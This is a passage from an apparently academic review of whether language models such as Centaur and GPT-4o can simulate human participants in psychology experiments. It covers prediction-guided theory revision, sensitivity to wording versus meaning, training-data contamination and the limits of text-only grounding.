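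### Using predictions to find a theory's mistakes

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that a good predictor can help improve explanations even if it is not itself an explanation. Some of a theory's errors come from slips and whims that nobody could have predicted, while others come from regularities that the theory has missed. The two kinds are hard to tell apart from the errors alone.

If a theory gives a probability of 0.1 to the option someone chose and Centaur gives it 0.12, the choice may have been a slip. If Centaur gives it 0.8, the choice was predictable and the theory missed something. Scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths introduced in 2020, uses a strong predictor in this way to find the cases most worth examining. Training the predictor usually requires a large dataset from the experiment in question, but Centaur can make predictions without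 that data.

A strong predictor can also show that researchers have underestimated how much there is to explain. Researchers often estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve given how inconsistent people are. In two experiments, Centaur scored well above the estimated ceiling, which was possible because standard estimates ignore patterns from one trial to the next. Without the earlier choices in its prompt, Centaur reached only about half the ceiling.

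Binz and colleagues tried regret minimisation on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, who chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. The experts' reliability ranged from 90% down to 60%. In one of the choices, the ratings were:

| Expert (reliability) | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (90%) | Positive | Negative |
| 2 (80%) | Negative | Positive |
| 3 (70%) | Negative | Positive |
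| 4 (60%) | Positive | Positive |

The original study had considered three strategies. A participant could count the positive ratings, which favours B by three to two. She could weight each positive rating by the expert's reliability and add them up, which also favours B, by 2.1 to 1.5. Or she could use take-the-best, which follows the most reliable expert whose ratings of the two products differ, and favours A. The participant in this example chose A.

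The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the participants' behaviour. One of its several explanations was that people count the positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this explanation into equations, which fitted the choices better than any of the three original strategies.

The comparison used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises both poor predictions and extra adjustable parameters, so lower scores are better. The tie-breaking rule scored 181.7, while Centaur scored 72.5. People's choices were evidently much more predictable than the rule suggested.

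Next, the researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions beat the rule's by the most. In all of them, the participant had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings overall but a positive one from a more reliable expert, like Product A. The rule looks at reliability only when there is a tie, so it could not account for these choices. The researchers therefore replaced it with a weighted average:

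product's score = σ × (take-the-best score) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

The number σ (sigma) lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between participants. In the take-the-best score, positive ratings from the four experts are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Product A therefore gets 1.125 and Product B gets 0.875. For a participant with σ = 0.9, the average is 1.21 for A and 1.09 for B, so she will probably choose A. With σ = 0.5, B has the higher average, 1.94 to 1.56. A second adjustable number sets how consistently the participant chooses the product with the higher score.

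This model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, with only two adjustable numbers per participant. Binz and colleagues also estimated how common each model was among the participants, and found an 83% probability that the new one was more common than any other candidate (a protected exceedance probability of 0.83). The comparison among the original set of models had instead favored weighting by reliability.

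### How much of the theory came from Centaur?

Psychologists already knew both strategies that the new model combines. The researchers chose the idea of combining them from several that DeepSeek-R1 generated. Centaur's predictions showed them how much better a model could do and which choices to examine. They then noticed what the ten choices had in common and decided to replace the strict rule with an average.

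The new model is also less of a departure from the old ones than it appears. Multiplying out the formula gives a single weighted sum, in which positive ratings from the four experts are worth:

1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ

With σ = 0.3, these weights are 1, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74. The original weighting by reliability, rescaled so that the first weight is 1, gives 1, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67. The old strategy is therefore almost a special case of the new model. The new model's main advantage is that it allows some participants to favour the best expert much more strongly than other participants do. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple strategies instead of weighting and adding, but their result is evidence only against the particular weights in the original study. A researcher could have reached a very similar model without Centaur by letting the weights vary between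 participants.

The formula also doesn't show how people choose. One participant might weigh all four experts while another switches between counting and following the best expert, and the formula could describe both quite well. Deciding between the two accounts of the product choices would require other evidence, such as which ratings people look at and in what order.

The new model also needs a test on new participants. Binz and colleagues seem to have revised it after examining some of the choices they then used to compare it with the others, which would give it an advantage over strategies psychologists had proposed beforehand.

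Even so, the case study is a partial answer to the objection from Bowers and colleagues. Centaur helped researchers find and correct a specific mistake in a theory, which is a modest theoretical gain. But the explanation is in the new equation, and the method would work equally well with a predictor that was nothing like a mind. The case study therefore supports using Centaur as a research tool without showing that it is a faithful simulator.

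### Does the objection apply to a proxy?

In the rock study, the predictions come from the GCM, a theory that rules out some results. If a student learns one more example of granite and nothing else changes, the GCM cannot predict that she will become less likely to call a new rock granite. If experiments reliably showed that people do become less likely to call it granite, that would count against the theory whichever map the researcher used.

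But the GCM takes the map as given. A map made from volunteers' ratings at least records how the rocks look to people. With GPT-4o's map, it is also unclear why a machine's ratings are so useful for predicting people. The sceptics are right that GPT-4o's six-point lead over the human map in the core GCM is prediction without explanation.

To predict activity in brain scans from Centaur's internal representations, Binz and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each participant and brain region. Orr and colleagues object that successful predictions show only that the representations contain useful information, not what that information is or how the brain uses it. The core GCM is less open to this criticism because none of its three adjustable numbers changes the relative positions of the rocks. The extended version has separate weights, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the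 original map was right.

Van Rooij and colleagues include perception among the capacities they think no learned model can capture. Even if they are right, a proxy only needs to provide usable similarities for a particular set of objects, and the researcher can check the similarities against people's behaviour.

Regret minimisation could also help explain the proxy's success. A researcher could run the GCM with both maps and find the photographs for which GPT-4o's map predicts learners' answers much better than the human map does. If many of them showed rocks with holes, for example, she could ask volunteers to rate how full of holes each rock looks and add those ratings to the human map. (Nosofsky and colleagues had already added holes as a feature, so she might find something else.) If the human map then predicted the answers as well as GPT-4o's, a feature that people can see and name would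 explain part of GPT-4o's advantage. If it did not, she would have to look for another explanation, such as GPT-4o recognising the types of rock.

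## Whether models respond to meaning or to wording

Researchers have to ask a model in words for what they need, whether that is a simulated answer or a similarity rating. The model can err by changing its answer when only the phrasing changes, say from "doctor" to "physician", or by keeping its answer when a small edit changes the meaning, such as replacing "guilty" with "innocent".

A model can fail by changing its answers when only the wording changes, or by not changing them when the meaning does, and a test for one failure can easily miss the other. For example, a model that gave every sentence the same rating would be perfectly stable under rephrasing but would miss every difference in meaning. People also make both errors, since they skip words and react to phrasing. A simulated participant therefore has to change its answers only when people do, and by about as much.

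### Small edits that change the meaning

The example of the elder's beard comes from a set of 30 that Schröder and colleagues wrote in 2025. They took moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had agreed closely with people and changed a few words in each so that it looked almost the same but meant something else. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the new versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, with the same instructions as the volunteers and some example ratings. The instructions warned that some behaviours might seem bizarre but were not errors.

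The table shows five of the pairs, with average ratings before and after the edit.

| Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Found a briefcase and looked for its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Helped a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |
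| Rescued a kitten from a tree → a tree from a kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed on the first four. On the last, its rating rose by 2.4 points, in the same direction as people's, but it still rated killing rats as wrong. Schröder and colleagues think LLMs generalise from similar text instead of similar meaning, so a sentence that shares most of its words with a familiar one gets much the same answer.

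The next table covers all 30 pairs. The third column of numbers shows how closely each judge's ratings of the new versions followed its own ratings of the originals. A figure near 1 means the edits made little difference to how the judge ordered the scenarios.

| Judge | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, new versions | Originals against new versions | Average size of shift |
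|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

Near-perfect agreement on the originals was easy to reach because most of these acts were plainly good or plainly bad, and people's average ratings bunch around 3 and −3. On 22 of the pairs, just sorting the originals into good and bad would give a correlation of about 0.99 with people's averages. The new versions are a harder test because many fall in the middle of the scale.

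Using people's ratings of the originals to predict their ratings of the new versions, ignoring every edit, would give a correlation of 0.54. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.53, no better than this baseline, and GPT-3.5's correlation was slightly lower. Llama's and Centaur's ratings shifted in response to the edits, but only a little more than half as far as people's.

The stability of Llama (0.80) and Centaur (0.83) did not differ significantly from that of people (0.54) after correction for multiple comparisons, but a test with 30 scenarios can easily miss a real difference. In another test, no single line relating old ratings to new ones could describe both people and Llama, or both people and Centaur.

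Centaur's extra training on millions of human choices made almost no difference here. This counts against its developers' claim about "any experiment", since rating a one-sentence story is a simple experiment that is easy to put into words. It is weaker evidence about gambling games, where mainly the numbers and button names in the text change from trial to trial.

Schröder and colleagues revised and retitled their paper in October 2026. In the revision, they are more cautious and find that the size of the drop varies by model.

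### Were the human ratings reliable?

People disagreed about the new versions, so their averages might simply be too noisy to match. The numbers rule this out. About 187 people rated each version, and the standard deviation of their ratings was typically about 2.2. The standard error of an average is then:

2.2 ÷ √187 ≈ 0.16

That is very small compared with the average shift of 2.20 points. Noise of this size could lower a perfect correlation to about 0.99, but not to 0.6.

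Even a precise average can mean little if the sentence confused people. Dillion and colleagues raise this objection in their 2026 study, citing the tree rescued from a kitten and a lift door closed "before an elderly mosquito could get in". When they asked people how confusing each scenario was, the new versions averaged 2.70 and the originals 1.45. People also disagreed more about the new versions.

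They then compared the errors of four models on the originals and the new versions. The models were 1.08 points further from people on the new versions. Adjusting for how confusing people found the items reduced this gap to 0.63, and also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with both no gap and the full original gap. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that items people disagree about may be harder for models.

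Adjusting for disagreement may also remove part of what Schröder and colleagues wanted to measure. A campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners makes sense as an item, but people disagreed about it more than about almost any other (standard deviation 2.93), presumably because they hold different views about prison. The edit turned an act that most people approve of into a contested one, and a model that understood the edit should have given a less favourable rating. Future tests should keep the items about the prisoners, the wheelchair and the rats, but should probably leave out those about the kitten and the mosquito.

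On the 72 new scenarios that Dillion and colleagues wrote, the models' errors were only 0.08 points larger than on the originals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These scenarios were an easier test, both because they were much clearer to people and because their wording changed along with their meaning. If a new scenario describes a worse injury in new words, even a model that relied heavily on wording could change its answer. The results show that models do well on clear, new material, but not that they respond to a one-word change in a familiar sentence.

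GPT-5 was among the four models, but the figures for the older items pool its results with those of three weaker models. A more direct test would give the best current models only the clear items from the original set, plus new pairs of the same kind.

Dillion and colleagues also found that GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5. Researchers could therefore use GPT-5 to screen materials before paying participants. They could not use its stated confidence to identify its mistakes, because its confidence in a moral rating had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how far that rating was from people's.

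### Altered stories about beliefs

The psychologist Tomer Ullman reported a similar failure in 2023, using stories that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In one standard story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and a woman who cannot see inside reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, and the model still answered that she would expect chocolate.

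The transparent bag is a clearer example than the tree and the kitten, because the altered story makes sense and has an obvious answer. But it has been public for more than three years, so a newer model that gets it right may have been trained on it. Testing whether a model now follows the story requires new alterations. Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model simulates people. Some people will read quickly and miss the word "transparent", and a faithful simulator should miss it about as often as people do.

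### Different parts of the meaning

Newer models often respond to changes in meaning. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* calculated how much a credibility label on a headline changed people's ratings, for each of 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. The changes in GPT-5.2's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 and were about the same size. Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, matched the pattern almost as well (0.85), but its ratings changed too little.

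However, a label that says "Inaccurate" is hard to overlook because it is a separate piece of information, whereas a changed word in a moral scenario is surrounded by text that suggests the old answer. Success with labels therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would notice that the prisoners were rightfully convicted.

A model can also respond to meaning but weigh parts of it differently than people do. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models moral dilemmas in which someone could break a rule, then varied the context in ways known to shift people's judgements. The variations changed the consequences of breaking the rule, added an emotional element, or changed the relationship between the people involved. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, in contrast to the inertia of GPT-4o-mini. But in Sauter and Schirmer's comparison survey, the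 variations that affected people most were not the ones that affected the models most.

This would be a serious problem for a psychologist using a model to plan an experiment. If she can test only one change to a dilemma and picks the one that shifts the model's rating most, she may choose the change that matters least to people, even if the model's ratings of the original dilemmas matched people's perfectly.

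Models can agree with people about someone's moral character but disagree about that person's motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people (867 people in all) about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but they described the whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile. In four of the five models, seeing the doctor as competitive also affected the judgement of character less than it did for people.

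The two groups had read different versions of the story, and Wu and Dreher wrote prompts that included each version and its readers' demographic profiles. The models' ratings changed little. Wu and Dreher caution that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of taking a particular reader's perspective, but it gives no sign that the added detail made the models respond like different groups of readers.

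### Rewording that should not matter

Researchers can more easily show that harmless rewording changes a model's answers, because the test needs no human data. Some earlier models changed their moral verdicts when the two options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on whether the narrator of an everyday conflict was in the wrong. Describing the same conflict from a different point of view reversed 21% to 27% of the verdicts. Adding cues that pushed towards blaming or excusing the narrator reversed 9% to 12%.

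Those figures alone do not show that the models differ from people. Readers often side with whoever is telling the story, and persuasive cues are designed to change people's minds. If a change of narrator reversed a quarter of people's verdicts too, a model whose verdicts never changed would simulate people less well than one whose verdicts changed as theirs did. The case against the models is clearer when no sensible reader would care about the change.

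*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) comes closer to that. It gave models a simulated stock-trading job in which they could break the rules, and varied details that were irrelevant to whether they should. It reports the effect of each kind of change as Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 (no relationship) to 1.

| What changed | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| Share traded, names of tools, name of the AI system or name of the manager | 0.11 to 0.16 |
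| Company name or formatting | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Wording and sentence structure | above 0.53 |

Harmless rewording raised Llama 3.3 70B's violation rate from zero to 88.7% of trials. For DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, the rate varied by about 71 percentage points between versions of the prompt. Changing the manager's name had some effect, but rewriting the sentences had a much larger one.

Three other models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, committed no violations in 27,000 trials. Stronger models may have largely overcome the problem, but the study suggests that these models may have recognised the well-known scenario and refused as a matter of course. A model that always refuses will look perfectly stable whether or not it understands the situation. The models were also not asked to act as human traders, so the result bears only indirectly on simulated participants.

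Dillion and colleagues cite benchmarks in which larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones to changes in text and formatting, though their own study did not test this. It would be a mistake to assume either that a 2026 frontier model has the same weakness as Llama 3.3 or that it has none.

Instability matters more in an experiment than in a simple survey because an experimenter usually can't change the meaning of a text without changing some of its words. Suppose she wants to know whether a polite request gets more help than a rude one, and writes three versions of each. The model's average willingness to help, on a ten-point scale, is:

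| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Rude | 5.3 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

(These figures are invented.) Politeness appears to add 0.4 points, but the three polite versions differ from one another by as much as 1.2. If the researcher had written only one version of each prompt, she could have found anything from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 0.7. Running the same two prompts a thousand times would not have revealed this, because repetition averages out only the model's random variation, not the effect of her phrasing.

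In *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, Yax and Palminteri treat variation between prompts as a separate problem from random variation in a model's answers. Results in human experiments can also depend on the particular story used, so careful psychologists test several. But testing extra versions on a model takes almost no effort, so there is little excuse for using only one.

### Centaur without its instructions

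A model that understands a task should predict people's choices less accurately if it isn't told what they were asked to do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best.

In one of them, participants read about trees with various amounts of leaves and branches, and learned which kinds grow well in each of two gardens. They pressed one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Liu and Ding changed the text that Centaur received in three ways:

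- **No instructions.** They removed the instructions and kept the record of the trials. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks. On two of them it also beat Llama.
- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text contained. Centaur again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and Llama on two.
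- **Choices only.** They removed everything except the keys that the participant had pressed. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks.

Centaur did significantly better with the full text than in any of these conditions, so both the instructions and the record helped. Liu and Ding still conclude that it does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

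The result with misleading instructions is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what a participant did, not to obey orders in the text. In the record, the participant sometimes pressed "J" and sometimes another key, so she was clearly not following the order. A human reader asked to predict her next choice would ignore the order too. Removing the instructions is also an imperfect test. In the garden task, the record includes the points each choice earned and the points the other choice would have earned, so a reader could soon work out what the participant was trying to do.

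The condition with only the keys is harder to explain away. A bare list of letters says nothing about gardens, trees or points, so Centaur must have relied on patterns in the sequence. Such patterns can be worth a lot. If a participant repeats her previous choice 80% of the time, a model that knows only this will have an average score of:

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

Guessing would score 0.69, so the model would have closed much of the gap between guessing and a good prediction without knowing what the keys did. Beating a cognitive model is therefore not enough to show that Centaur understands a task, at least on the two tasks where the letters alone were sufficient.

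Liu and Ding do not think their results invalidate the general approach. They recommend testing such models with unusual inputs, which would reveal whether the models rely on cues that happen to work in ordinary data. A fairer input here would be a truthful but unfamiliar instruction, such as asking people to find the slot machine that pays *least*. Volunteers would change their behaviour from the first few trials, and Centaur would have to predict that change from the instruction because it would have few earlier choices to learn from.

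General-purpose models vary in how they treat instructions about how to decide. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) describes a study by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim that used the trolley problem and similar dilemmas. In the trolley problem, someone can save several people from a runaway tram by causing the death of one. A utilitarian judges by the outcome and saves the larger number, while a deontologist holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome.

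GPT-4 gave utilitarian answers and essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two approaches when asked to. Of four models from other companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to such instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answers closest to people's. So a researcher who needs a model that follows instructions well, for example to play a person with strong principles, can't assume that its answers will also resemble people's.

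### What wording does to a map

The prompt in the rock study could have distorted GPT-4o's similarity ratings in the same ways. Sanders and colleagues tried two prompts, and the longer one added advice about the scale, such as reserving 8 and 9 for rocks that are alike in almost every respect and 1 and 2 for rocks that differ in every way that matters visually.

The advice in the longer prompt raised the ratings, but they still correlated at 0.923 with the ratings from the shorter prompt. The average match between the map and the eight human axes was 0.746 for the shorter prompt and 0.750 for the longer one. The match differed most for roughness, at 0.70 and 0.73.

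The maps were so alike because the scaling method uses only the order of the ratings. If the model rates three pairs 1, 2 and 5 with the shorter prompt and 3, 5 and 7 with the longer one, the order is the same, and so is the map. Such shifts are a problem when the model simulates a volunteer, because a 5 is a different answer from a 2, but they don't affect the map.

With a correlation of 0.923, some pairs could still have changed places in the order. That need not alter the map much either, because scattered changes largely cancel out across each rock's many ratings, although changes that all go in one direction would not.

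The two prompts were only a mild test of this, because both asked for visual similarity and differed only in how to use the scale. If a researcher left out the word "visually", a model might rate geological similarity instead. A geologist might call granite and rhyolite similar because they have much the same chemical composition, but a beginner probably would not, because granite is coarse-grained and rhyolite is mostly fine-grained. If the model's ratings rose for every such pair, the order of the ratings would change systematically and the map would put the two rocks too close together. The GCM would then predict that beginners confuse them more often than they do.

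Tied ratings are another weakness. If a prompt encouraged a model to stay near the middle of the scale, the model could give most pairs one of the same two or three whole numbers, and much of their ranking would be lost. GPT-4o avoided this because its ratings were weighted averages, but the other VLMs gave only whole numbers, and Sanders and colleagues did not try the longer prompt on them.

The protection also fails if a researcher changes the prompt partway through. Suppose the model rates granite and diorite a 5 under the shorter prompt, then rates granite and obsidian a 5 under the longer one, though it would have rated that pair a 2 under the shorter prompt. Combined in one table, the ratings make granite look as similar to obsidian as to diorite. An update to the model during data collection could cause the same error without the researcher noticing.

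Versions of multidimensional scaling that use the size of the ratings, like the one used to make the human map, are more sensitive to how a prompt changes the ratings. Multiplying every rating by the same number would not distort the map, but a prompt that stretched the low end of the scale and squeezed the high end would.

Some proxies use no map. A theory of how emotional phrases affect memory, for instance, might put a model's rating of how pleasant each phrase is directly into an equation. If a new prompt raised only the ratings of unpleasant phrases, the theory's predictions would change too. The University of Marburg's *Neue Publikation zur Evaluierung von Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Angelike and Heck on such ratings for multi-word phrases. They examine how the choice of model, the response format and the examples in the prompt affect the quality of the ratings.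 They separately check how much the ratings vary between such choices and how well they agree with human ratings. Researchers need both checks because ratings could be stable across prompts and still measure something other than what the researcher asked about.

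## How training data shapes agreement with people

A model can agree with people because its training text describes what people did in the same experiment, or disagree because the text leaves out much of what people learn by tasting, touching and moving. Since the text comes from millions of writers, a model may learn how people in general would answer without learning how one person differs from another.

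### Experiments in the training text

In *Using LLMs in sensory service research*, Imschloss, Sarstedt and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o about several effects that matter to shops and restaurants, including the kiki-bouba effect, in which people match the made-up word "kiki" to a spiky shape and "bouba" to a round one. GPT-4o made the same matches and mentioned the effect by name. It also described lavender as calming, as many web pages do.

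GPT-4o did worse on a less famous result. In a field experiment in a gift shop, Mattila and Wirtz found that customers were more satisfied when the scent suited the music, with lavender for slow music and grapefruit for fast. Imschloss and colleagues described each combination to GPT-4o separately and asked it to rate how satisfied a customer would be, from 1 to 7.

| | Lavender | Grapefruit |
|---|---|---|
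| Slow music | 6 | 6 |
| Fast music | 5 | 5 |

The separate ratings depended only on the music. But when the researchers described a matching shop and a mismatched one in the same prompt, GPT-4o predicted that customers would prefer the matching one. The separate ratings simulate the experiment more fairly, because each customer in the gift shop experienced only one combination. Describing both shops together shows the model which difference the researcher cares about.

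Imschloss and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reproduces sensory effects best when its training text describes them explicitly. Their evidence is weak. They report one whole-number rating per description, so rounding could hide a small benefit of matching. And if GPT-4o names an effect, that does not prove it recalled its answer, just as a psychologist who has read about "kiki" and "bouba" may still find that "kiki" sounds spiky.

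A better test compares a famous experiment with a new one on the same effect. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) did this with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. Its digital twins, language models prompted to answer as particular real people, showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but failed to reproduce it in a newly designed one. If the twins had learned a general tendency to accept defaults, it should have appeared in both. The two experiments differed in more than their fame, so one pair can't establish that the twins were following the published literature, but Peng and colleagues saw the same tendency in other studies.

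### How researchers test for contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included the material used to test it. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they usually have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

One approach is to test whether a model can reproduce the material. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality, values and morals. They removed the most important word from each item, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to fill it in. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and the average model 39%. They also gave models only a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item. On a scale of similarity in meaning to the real items, the average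 model's attempts scored 0.31, about the same as a general definition of the trait (0.32), and GPT-5's scored 0.56.

Han and colleagues also count two other abilities as contamination. Models could nearly always identify which trait an item measured, and the stronger ones could choose answers that produced a requested score. But neither ability requires memorising the item, because anyone who understands the word "reserved" can guess that the item is about extraversion and work out how to answer it to seem outgoing. That leaves the evidence of memorised wording, which is convincing for GPT-5 and a few others but not for all 21 models.

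Another approach is to show a model an original text among altered copies and see whether it picks the original. A model might pick it just because it reads better. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of what models know about places, shows why a control is necessary. One model it tested, Jev-1.14, favoured the original description 38.5% of the time, when chance would give 25%. But it also favoured the original 31.0% of the time for unpublished descriptions, and the difference between the two figures could have been due to chance.

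A model can also know an experiment's wording without knowing its result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tests whether a model knows the result by giving it only a paper's reference and main claim, then asking for the effect size. The researchers flagged any study where the model came within 0.05 standard deviations. This test will flag some lucky guesses, and it will miss studies where the model has learned the direction of an effect but not its size.

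The largest check for recall of psychology experiments is in *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 50 models on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning, such as deciding who is to blame for an accident. The researchers gave models the materials of published experiments, without internet access, and asked for the title of the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 29 exact titles out of 175. The closeness of its titles to the real ones was not significantly related to how well it matched people's answers (a correlation of 0.11). This suggests that recall explains little of the agreement, though a model can learn a finding from textbooks and news stories that never mention the paper's title.

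The most direct solution is to use material too new to be in the training data. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends this for commercial models, but warns that outsiders can't verify a model's stated training cutoff. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. Many of the experiments came out after GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the simulated and real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. GPT-4 could hardly have done so well overall if it had been guessing on the new studies.

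TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes a similar success on questions nobody had yet answered, so recall isn't the whole explanation. But a new experiment may test an idea that earlier studies have already tested. If dozens of published studies find that people give more when they are shown one named child than when they are shown a statistic about thousands, a model can predict the result of the next such study without having seen it. That is useful to a researcher planning the study, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would predict behaviour in a situation psychologists have not yet explored.

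### What people learn from their senses

People often write about whether a flower is beautiful, but seldom about how their muscles move when they pick one. A model trained mainly on text should therefore match people better on questions about beauty than on questions about muscle movement.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this by comparing model and human ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales were not about a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting or calming a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a given sense, such as smell, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a part of the body, such as the torso. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, and the human ratings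 came from two published collections.

People don't fully agree on such ratings, so the researchers used the agreement between pairs of people as their standard. The table shows how often a model's agreement with individual people was not detectably lower than this standard.

| Kind of rating | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not about a sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
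| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Xu and colleagues also compared how models and people organise the words by their similarity across several ratings. For example, pasta and roses may both get high ratings for smell, but pasta is more like noodles once appearance and taste count too. On this measure, the OpenAI models agreed with people almost as well about the senses as about the non-sensory ratings (the correlation was about 0.02 lower), but much less about movement (about 0.21 lower). Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and movement. So the steady decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor ratings is clearer for some models than for others, but all four were weak on movement.

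The OpenAI models did much worse on movement than on the senses. This gap is hard to explain by the models recalling the published ratings, because both sets of ratings come from the same collection.

GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, matched people's vision-related ratings better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM did. They also did better on ratings of touch and of how easily a word brings an image to mind. The advantage for touch makes sense because a picture of a cactus, for example, contains much information about how it would feel. But GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the images may not explain the whole difference. Training on images also did not guarantee success, since Gemini had none of the sensory and motor successes in the table.

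A learner can acquire knowledge about a sense it lacks. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. How much a model can learn this way seems to depend on the kind of sensation. Imschloss and colleagues report that Marjieh and colleagues had GPT models judge the similarity of pairs of sensations. The best model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.84 to 0.92 for pitch, loudness and colour, but at only 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute playing the same note.

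The high figures are less impressive than they look because the models received the tones as numbers, such as 72.6 and 74.1 decibels, and the colours as numerical codes. A model could compare the loudness of two tones fairly well by subtracting one number from the other, without any knowledge of what loud sounds are like. It has no such shortcut for comparing the tastes of coffee and chocolate. Smell may be similar to taste. In *Paint by Odor* (2026), a study of 20 household odours, a language model's descriptions were broader than people's but somewhat stereotyped.

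Newer models still have trouble with the physical world. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers for text, 58% for images and 43% for video. By comparison, the average answers of one half of the human participants accounted for over 90% of the variation in the other half's, after a standard correction for sample size. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning. Wu and colleagues point out that video also makes the input much longer, so a poor grasp of physical events may not be the only cause of the lower video score.

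People's bodies also affect what they choose to do. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 176 people and GPT-4o a list of objects in a living room and asked for activities to pass the time. Relaxing and household activities made up 32% of people's suggestions but 5% of GPT-4o's. Mental or artistic activities made up 74% of GPT-4o's. Playing the kalimba (a small thumb piano) and similar musical activities accounted for 11% of GPT-4o's suggestions and 1% of people's. When another person was in the room, 58% of people's suggestions were for more than one player, and GPT-4o made far fewer of these.

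Lu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to GPT-4o's lack of a body. Another possible cause is that its developers trained it to give answers that users like, whereas a volunteer who suggests lying on the sofa isn't trying to impress anyone. Consistent with this, the human judges rated GPT-4o's activities as more fun and more novel than people's.

### People in general and people in particular

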